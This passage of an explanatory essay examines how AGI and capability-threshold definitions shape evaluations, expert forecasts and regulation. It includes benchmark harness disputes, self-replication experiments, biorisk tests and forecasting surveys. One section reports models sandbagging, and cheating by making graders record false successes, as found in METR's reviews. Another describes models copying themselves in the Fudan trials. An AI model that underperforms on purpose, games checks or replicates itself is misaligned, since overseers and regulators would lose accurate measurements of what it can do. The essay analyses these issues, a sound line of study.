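METR also tested work that requires judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The imaginary law would therefore cover Astra if the evaluator chose programming tasks, but probably not if it chose research design, which is also part of an AI researcher's week.

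In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between tests and ordinary work is very large. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from his method, since he compares the companies' data with extrapolations instead of METR's direct measurements. But METR also expects time horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work, so a threshold written in hours needs to specify the kind of work it covers.

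### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and scores more for using fewer moves. About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9%.

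ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both that score and a much lower one for the same model playing the same games. The harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game, was different.

| | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes that it chooses to write | Its earlier reasoning, with a summary when the record gets too long |
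| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Score at the "low" reasoning setting | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Cost of the best run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra.

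ARC Prize still defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. OpenAI replies that its products already use the other settings, so those settings better represent what customers get. Both positions are reasonable because the two setups measure different things, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

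If a regulator set the cut-off at 80%, Astra would be below it on the standard result and above it on the other, so the regulator would have to choose which result to use. Training compute avoids this problem because it stays the same whatever software someone later connects to the model. A capability threshold cannot apply to a model alone in the same way, because a model can only do things as part of a system.

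For a dangerous ability, the relevant system is the strongest one a likely user could buy or build. If a regulator tests a model with a poor memory, the results reveal little about what it could do for an attacker who gives it a good memory. But developers cannot try every tool users might invent, and a new harness can raise a model's abilities months after release. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled without further training. A law that required tests only when a new model was released would miss such a change. A standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, since otherwise a developer could look safer by testing its model with worse tools.

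### Did the models copy themselves?

Even a yes-or-no threshold can produce opposite results. Fudan University researchers found that two models had crossed a red line on self-replication, while Shanghai AI Laboratory found that they had not. In December 2024, the Fudan researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) tools for operating a computer. They counted a trial as a success when the model created a live, separate copy of itself. Llama succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%.

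In results reported in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory also used a yellow line as an early warning. For self-replication, most models were below both lines, and some reasoning models were between them.

Chance is unlikely to explain the groups' different results, because one of the models succeeded in nine trials out of ten. The groups may have used different tools and instructions, or they may have defined the red line differently. "Self-replication" could mean copying files and starting a second program on the same computer, or it could mean renting a server, moving there without permission and surviving an attempt to shut the copy down. A model could easily do the first but not the second.

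The Fudan result is stronger evidence about what the models can do than the Shanghai result. If Fudan recorded its successes correctly, the models could copy themselves in at least one setup, even if they later failed in another. The Shanghai result could still be right about a red line that required more than Fudan's test did. If a treaty banned "self-replicating AI" without specifying what counts as a copy, which tools the model is given and which obstacles it must overcome, both laboratories could report their results honestly and still disagree about whether a model fell under the ban.

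### Best attempts and consistent ones

Most tests measure whether a model can do something, but its users often need to know whether it will do it every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this difference by giving 18 models 544 easy prompts, such as counting the steamless coffee mugs in a picture. The prompts came in groups of four closely related versions, and each model tried them repeatedly.

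The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues credited a group only if the model was consistently right across attempts and versions, the average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between best-case and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

These numbers probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong, and they preferred failures that would look absurd. The gap is also partly arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent attempts, will almost always get at least one of four attempts right, but it will get all four right only 89% of the time.

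For most misuse, a model's best attempt matters more than its typical one. Suppose a model breaks into a computer system on 5% of attempts. An attacker who lets it try fifty times has a 92% chance of getting in, if the attempts are independent, and knows at once when one works. An evaluator who ran the test once and reported a failure would badly underestimate the danger.

Consistency matters more when users rely on every answer, as a hospital does with software that reads prescriptions. Inconsistency also limits some kinds of misuse. If a project has 30 steps, the model gets each one right 97% of the time, and nobody can spot the mistakes, the project succeeds only about 40% of the time. An expert who can check each step would do much better. A poor result on *Humanity's First Exam* is therefore a good reason not to let a model work unsupervised, but it is weak evidence that the model can't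 help somebody do harm.

### Biological tests after saturation

Companies have relied heavily on written questions to test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the tests companies had reported by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three most common public question sets, models had largely saturated the two covering general laboratory research and textbook knowledge. On the third, a harder test of practical virology problems, they had outscored human experts, who averaged 22.1% in their own specialities.

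A low score on such tests is fairly good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is much harder to interpret, because answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory, obtaining equipment and avoiding detection.

Companies often disclosed too little about the remaining evaluations for outsiders to judge them. In one of Anthropic's trials, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the company set its cut-off for significant extra risk at five times that baseline. Epoch AI asked whether that meant a score of 125%, since Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Companies have good reasons to withhold details that could help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores is unlikely to do so.

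To assess whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic relied mostly on specialists who worked with the model and judged its advice. MCNAIR's reviewers agreed that the model probably had not reached the threshold, but they noted that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model. They calculated that the people who took the same test had resources worth 2 to 10 times as much as the model's. They couldn't be sure this affected the score, since Anthropic had not shown how the model performed with a larger budget. They also found no sign that the company had asked outsiders to assess the biological and chemical risks, although it had done so for some other dangers.

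### When a model recognizes a test

All of these methods rely on the model trying to do the task. A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also cheat, for example by making the marking program record a success.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of the first problem. Their software detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them than on the road. The legal limit stayed the same, but passing the test no longer showed that a car met it on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas an AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

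METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading, but this evidence depended on the company's honesty.

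A model's score on a task can be too low because of sandbagging or too high because of undetected cheating. METR has people check suspicious runs and correct the scores, but this becomes difficult when cheating is common. In June 2026, METR said it could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem Metavert attributes to cheating. A threshold written in hours therefore could not be applied to the model.

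Evaluators also need access to a model's reasoning to check it. Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning, but ARC Prize could not read that reasoning. An outside evaluator may therefore have to choose between a setup that shows more of the model's ability and one that makes its reasoning easier to inspect. A developer could give evaluators both, but a law would probably have to require it.

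### Who has to prove it

Once a test saturates, the verdict may depend on who has the burden of proof.

| Evidence | If the regulator must show danger | If the developer must show safety |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails a good test despite serious effort | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| The model passes an easy test, and nobody has a harder one | Not crossed | Crossed |
| The model fails, but it may have recognized the test | Not crossed | Crossed |
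| The model passes a realistic and difficult test | Crossed | Crossed |

The burden of proof changes the outcome only in the table's two middle rows, but better models will produce more results like those. Anthropic accepted the burden for Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but it turned on stronger safeguards because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Epoch AI thought this was largely justified. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepted "some uncertainty" and judged the model to be below the higher threshold. This time it had expert evidence of the model's weaknesses, so the decisions are not necessarily inconsistent, but it required less certainty than it had for Opus 4.

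One practical argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the model, the test results and the money to design harder tests. If a regulator had to prove danger, a developer would benefit when existing tests stopped being informative and would have little reason to replace them. But a developer that had to prove safety would have a reason to design tests that its model fails, perhaps by giving it too little time or poor tools, so someone else would need to choose the tests or at least be able to repeat them.

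The main objection to placing a strict burden on developers is that nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability under every possible setup. Such a burden would eventually put every strong model over every threshold, including harmless ones. How serious this is depends on what developers must do once a model crosses the threshold. An unnecessary filter on biology questions annoys some researchers, but the developer can remove it when a better test becomes available. A regulator would need stronger evidence before ordering a company to stop development, because an unnecessary order could cost the company billions of dollars.

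## How the definition chosen changes expert forecasts

Lawmakers have to guess what models will be able to do by the time a law takes effect. Many rely on expert forecasts, which news reports tend to shorten to phrases such as "AGI by 2030". Whether such a forecast comes true depends on its resolution criteria, the written conditions for judging whether the event has happened. Experts can give dates decades apart for two sets of criteria that sound alike.

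### Every task or every occupation

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. In one question, the group asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, which 774 people answered, it asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Some respondents gave a probability for a set year and others gave a year for a set probability, and AI Impacts combined the answers into one forecast per question.

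The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. But an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do everything a surgeon does, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. Respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before giving a date for all occupations. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't.

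*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), based on an earlier survey of 352 researchers, also found this gap, putting the 50% point 45 years away for all tasks and 122 years away for full automation of labour. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. That change was still smaller than the difference between the two questions in 2023.

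Wording can also make less difference than it should. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked about machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This is an easier standard than doing every task, but respondents gave a 50% chance of machines meeting it by 2060, almost the same date that the earlier survey implied for every task. They may have been answering a general question about human-level AI without paying much attention to the details.

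Someone arguing for an early or late date can therefore cite whichever of the survey's two answers supports it. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cited only the 2116 figure to argue that AI experts are far more conservative than company executives. The survey's 2047 figure would have made the contrast much weaker.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has two long-running questions with much more exact criteria. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one. Each question requires a single system to pass four tests.

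| Kind of test | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize, from a former contest for chat programs | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average on questions from many academic subjects |
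| Maths or programming | The 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths section, working from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (March 2026) relayed a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick that AI had met three of the four tests for weakly general AI. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left the Atari game. The question requires one system to pass all four tests, but a later model could probably repeat these three results, so Mollick's reliance on three different models is a fairly weak objection to his claim.

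The Turing test is harder to settle. GPT-4.5 passed only the five-minute version with ordinary interrogators. Expert judges might identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes this test as very demanding and the end of the contest as regrettable. Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* resolved as "Ambiguous". The question on weakly general AI is still open, and someone will eventually have to judge whether a machine would have won the discontinued prize.

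The criteria for general AI also exist in two versions. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the March 2026 text, which requires a model to score at least 90% on average across academic subjects. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site, also requires at least 75% in every subject. A model that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would pass under the Metaculus text and fail under the copy, although Manifold promises to follow the same criteria.

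According to the Manifold copy, the question can resolve through a demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Greg Brockman said in September that he thought "we're there", but this did not meet the second condition because he said nothing about the question's four tests.

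The forecasts for the two questions have moved very differently.

| Median forecast | Around November 2025 | October 2026 | Middle half of forecasts, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | October 2027 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | June 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The forecast date for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the date for weakly general AI hardly changed. One likely reason is that the remaining uncertainty about the easier target, weakly general AI, depends much less on AI progress than on whether anyone chooses to train a leading model on an old Atari game and how strictly someone interprets the Turing test.

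In another Metaculus question, the median forecast is that the first superintelligent AI will arrive about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general" AI. That sum is only approximate, because medians don't add exactly, and far fewer people answered the question on superintelligence. The order could still make sense if forecasters expect AI to surpass people intellectually before it can build a model car, which the definition of "general" AI requires.

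Others worry that the general-AI criteria are too easy. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that a system that the market's creator would not call AGI would resolve the Metaculus question. Only a handful of people took part, so the figure is weak evidence. But all four tests are fixed tasks, so a developer could train a model to pass them without giving it much ability to learn anything else.

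### One belief, three dates

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster believes the best model can complete half of the software tasks that take a person 40 hours, and expects that task length to double every four months. Three newspapers ask her when AGI will arrive, each using a different definition.

If AGI means completing half of the tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours, the length of task that AI completes half the time has to double twice from 40 hours. That takes eight months. If AGI means completing half of the tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours, that length has to grow fiftyfold, which takes 5.6 doublings. The strictest newspaper's definition requires success on 80% of the year-long tasks. Under METR's formula with a β of 1, the 50% length then has to reach 8,000 hours, four times the working year, which takes 7.6 doublings.

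A colleague agrees about today's model but expects each doubling to take eight months.

| What the newspaper means by AGI | Doubling every four months | Doubling every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of month-long tasks | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Half of year-long tasks | October 2028 | September 2030 |
| 80% of year-long tasks | June 2029 | January 2032 |

The first forecaster's dates span almost two years, although she never changed her mind about AI. If the newspaper with the strictest definition of AGI interviews her and the one with the most lenient definition interviews her colleague, readers will see "AGI by June 2029" from her and "AGI by April 2028" from him. They will conclude that he expects faster progress, when he expects progress to be half as fast as she does.

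### What the forecasts of 2026 describe

The forecasts that people quoted in late 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, but they describe quite different events.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach several named milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The harder milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), requires AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

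Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* contrasts this with his "full AGI", which could also do exceptional work such as developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, reserves "AGI" for something close to Legg's full AGI. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

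The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the most detailed definition. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster, date in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
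|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April–May | Most of its panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
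| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | Same | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Legg's latest figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, and Erdil's comes from *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published. The AI Futures Project assumes in its figures that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

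The forecasts in the last two rows are conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. This implies about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, half of the 80%. The forecast event also includes a delay that the other forecasts lack, because a majority of experts has to recognise AGI after somebody builds it. A footnote in the institute's article describes a harder standard, under which AI must beat "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

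### Where the forecasters really disagree

Hassabis seems more optimistic than Legg when their forecasts are compared for the same event, even though Legg's date is earlier. Legg's date is for minimal AGI, and he said in the earlier interview that full AGI would follow three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2033. Hassabis expects something similar to full AGI by about October 2029. The comparison could change if Legg has since shortened his interval.

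The gap between Erdil's 2040 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 exaggerates their disagreement, because automating all work is much harder than automating AI research. Their forecasts for more similar events are a better comparison. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% for nearly the same thing before 2028. The remaining gap reflects a real disagreement, probably about how much AI that helps with research will speed up further progress.

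The Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition is also only part of the reason for its late dates. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes for the same 80% success rate. Reaching eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or about five months at the pace Faisal reported of one doubling every 3.6 months. The panel therefore expected much slower progress than this pace, even on a clearly defined task.

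Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to give the panel's late dates less weight, but they are weaker evidence about 2050 than about 2027, because progress in software may be a poor guide to progress in the last few professions in which people still outperform machines.

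### Who changed a date and who changed a definition

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved between August and November, although the event being forecast stayed mostly the same. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. By November, all of the forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They changed their forecasts because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by then.

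However, the group had previously focused on a different milestone, the "Automated Coder", which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. The April date of mid-2028 and the November date of 2027 are about a year apart, but this gap understates how much the forecast changed, because the November date is for the harder milestone.

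Hassabis moved his forecast date earlier, though he still requires the full range of human cognition. Legg raised his estimate for minimal AGI from 50% by 2028 to 65% before 2028. On Metaculus, the forecast date for general AI changed, and the requirement of 75% in every subject apparently disappeared. Leading models already do well on those questions, so removing the requirement probably explains little of the change in date.

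When experts define AGI differently, putting their forecasts on one chart can show whether each person's date is getting earlier or later, but it is much less useful for judging who expects faster progress. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, charted a group of researchers' forecasts using a shared definition of AGI, under which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admitted that for some of the researchers this was "a bit of a stretch".

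### How forecasts reach regulation

Governments can use some forecasts to estimate how much work a law will create. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many released models will exceed different compute thresholds by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They divided that compute among large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

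| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | – | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

Here too, the answer depends on the definition, even when beliefs about progress stay the same. A government office that can review 20 models a year could probably keep up with the relative threshold through 2028. Under the EU's figure of 10^25, it would have to review an average of about 37 new models a year, with the number rising each year.

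Neither forecast exactly matches the number of models a law will cover. Kumar and Manning left out unreleased models and modified versions of existing ones, which could increase an office's workload, but they included models that developers might never offer in Europe. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations suggests that the number of models above that threshold may be growing more slowly than Kumar and Manning expected.

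Other forecasts affect how soon governments think they have to act. Lifland and colleagues argue that if SAR is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow AI development, because companies are not on track to make such a system safe. The AI Futures Project published proposals for US regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30.

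If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would take effect in July 2028. That would be too late to govern the development of a superhuman AI researcher that arrived in 2027, but more than twenty years before 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI. Senators could therefore cite serious forecasters in support of either hurrying or delaying, depending on which definition they used.

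Regulators would do better to use forecasts of the event most relevant to the risk each rule addresses. A rule about runaway AI research should depend on when AI can do that research, even if AI can't yet replace lawyers. Forecasts of full automation are more relevant to unemployment insurance. A model may be able to help people make biological weapons before AI reaches either milestone, so a late forecast for AGI is a poor reason to delay a rule about those weapons.

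### The case for strict definitions

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI should mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and that companies promise it within a few quarters by setting a much lower bar. Like a stricter Turing test, a high standard for AGI can be honest if its author fixes it in advance, even though it may seem like a way never to admit that AGI has arrived.

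A lenient definition can also be honest if it is set in advance. The consultancy Forrester published its definition of AGI 13 months before it assessed GPT-6 Astra. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concluded that Astra met the definition and that AGI had arrived, though only the first of four stages. People who want a higher standard can reject that conclusion, but they can't accuse Forrester of writing the definition to suit Astra.

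A precise definition also makes a forecast testable. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without saying precisely what would count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a prediction that events could prove false, and described the progress that would have to happen before then for it to come true. Redwood thought the prediction was unlikely to come true. Readers will soon be able to check both Anthropic's forecast and Redwood's doubts.

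Better forecasters would not remove the need for this work. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at traditional forecasting questions, and complains that prediction markets and Metaculus mislead users by "gaming resolution criteria". An AI forecaster given the question on weakly general AI would still have to estimate the chance that somebody explores all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

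The main weakness of a definition fixed in advance is that it can become irrelevant. The Loebner test seemed a reasonable choice in 2020, before the contest ended and before AI could do much research. A commenter on *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argued that fully automating AI software research would matter more than being able to win the medal. Forecasters can leave the old question unchanged and add a new one, so their record on the old question still counts. A legislator who relied on the old question would need to notice that it no longer described the danger.

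## Whether redefining AI changes how risky the public thinks it is

Legislators are more likely to act on a danger if voters are worried about it. The AI effect could leave voters less worried, because people who dismiss each new feat as mere computation may not notice that machines are becoming more dangerous.

Suppose a nurse reads that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and decides that proving theorems never took real intelligence. This makes her feel less threatened by AI, so she stops supporting a bill to regulate it. Any of these steps could fail. She might never see the news, or it might impress her. She might also decide that AI isn't intelligent but fear it anyway, as people fear viruses.

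Experiments show that reading about AI changes what people consider essential to being human, and that warnings about AI make them more afraid. Surveys link fear of AI to support for regulating it. But it is still conjecture that people feel safer once they stop seeing a machine as intelligent.

### What people revise after reading about AI

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published a set of experiments on this in 2023. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. A survey supported this division, as its 200 respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but by much more on the distinctive ones.

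Santoro and Monin then had about 800 people read an article, half about an "Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. The people who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher than the people who had read about trees did. The result was the same when the researchers simply told participants that AI was improving. About 5,100 people took part in the five studies. Simmons reports the direction of the change but not its size, and so does Santoro and Monin's summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

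Santoro and Monin call this result the "AI effect", but the term usually means something else. They had expected participants to rate logic and language as less essential after reading about AI, which would have been closer to the usual meaning, but participants did not. They also asked about being human rather than about intelligence, and someone can think that logic is essential to humanity and still deny that a program using logic is intelligent. Nor do the ratings measure how dangerous AI seems.

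The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by new advances.

A later experiment seems to point the other way. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that after exposure to language models, people considered attributes of mind less unique to humans and rated their own minds more highly. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because an attribute such as breathing can be essential to humans without being unique to them.

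The kind of machine may also matter. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, participants attributed a humanlike mind to AI that had social and emotional abilities, and then judged real people to be less human. The effect reversed when the AI had abilities beyond those of any human. People might therefore distinguish themselves much less sharply from a friendly chatbot than from a chess computer.

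### Names, warnings and fear

A name can affect when people expect a technology to arrive. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked US adults how many years away several kinds of AI were. Excluding answers of "never", the median guess was two years for "artificial general intelligence" but five for "human-level AI", although many researchers use the two terms for much the same thing. The median for "superintelligence", which should be harder to build than human-level AI, was also five years. Many respondents were probably guessing from the sound of the words.

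The Swedish survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) did not name the technology but described it as computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Most respondents did not expect this ever to happen, and 12% expected it within ten years. The American medians are not directly comparable because they leave out everyone who answered "never". Neither result shows that a name changes how dangerous people think AI is.

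A 2019 experiment in GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* came closer to testing that. Researchers asked randomly chosen groups of Americans whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. More than eight in ten agreed, and the wording made almost no difference. But all three terms were familiar, and almost anyone can support careful management, so the experiment could easily have missed the effect of a more alarming word.

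The US executive branch now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", which makes it worth testing whether the name changes how risky the public thinks AI is. Researchers could borrow the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which participants gave their views on AI, read a packet of articles that either did or did not describe AI in human terms, and then gave their views again. A new experiment could give everyone the same articles and vary only the name used for AI.

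There is better evidence that warnings increase fear. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. According to the University of Zurich, the headlines about catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation.

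*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before a Harvard book talk to 70% after it. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend and began with a very high estimate, so the general public might react differently. Attendees had also just heard an argument that AI is dangerous, rather than news that AI had solved a hard problem.

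### Anthropic's staff and the public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026 for *The AI expectations gap*, asking both groups mostly the same questions. They asked when AI would match a skilled expert at each of eight tasks, ranging from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

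The true gap may be larger. Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the survey, that 12% to 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Including them would reduce the 39% to 31–34%. The employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions.

This comparison is weak evidence about redefinition. People who discount a machine's feat usually accept that the machine performed it, as Searle did with Deep Blue, so the two groups could agree about what AI can do today even if the public were discounting its achievements. Sacher and colleagues did not ask whether those achievements showed intelligence. Their results do show that people can agree about what AI does now and still disagree greatly about what it will do in four years, though part of that disagreement could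 be about what "Nobel-level" means.

Sacher and colleagues think the difference comes from people's experience of AI. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic employees. More than half of the employees thought that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. These differences may partly arise because many Anthropic employees write software, which AI does well. Anthropic employees also have a financial interest in the technology's success.

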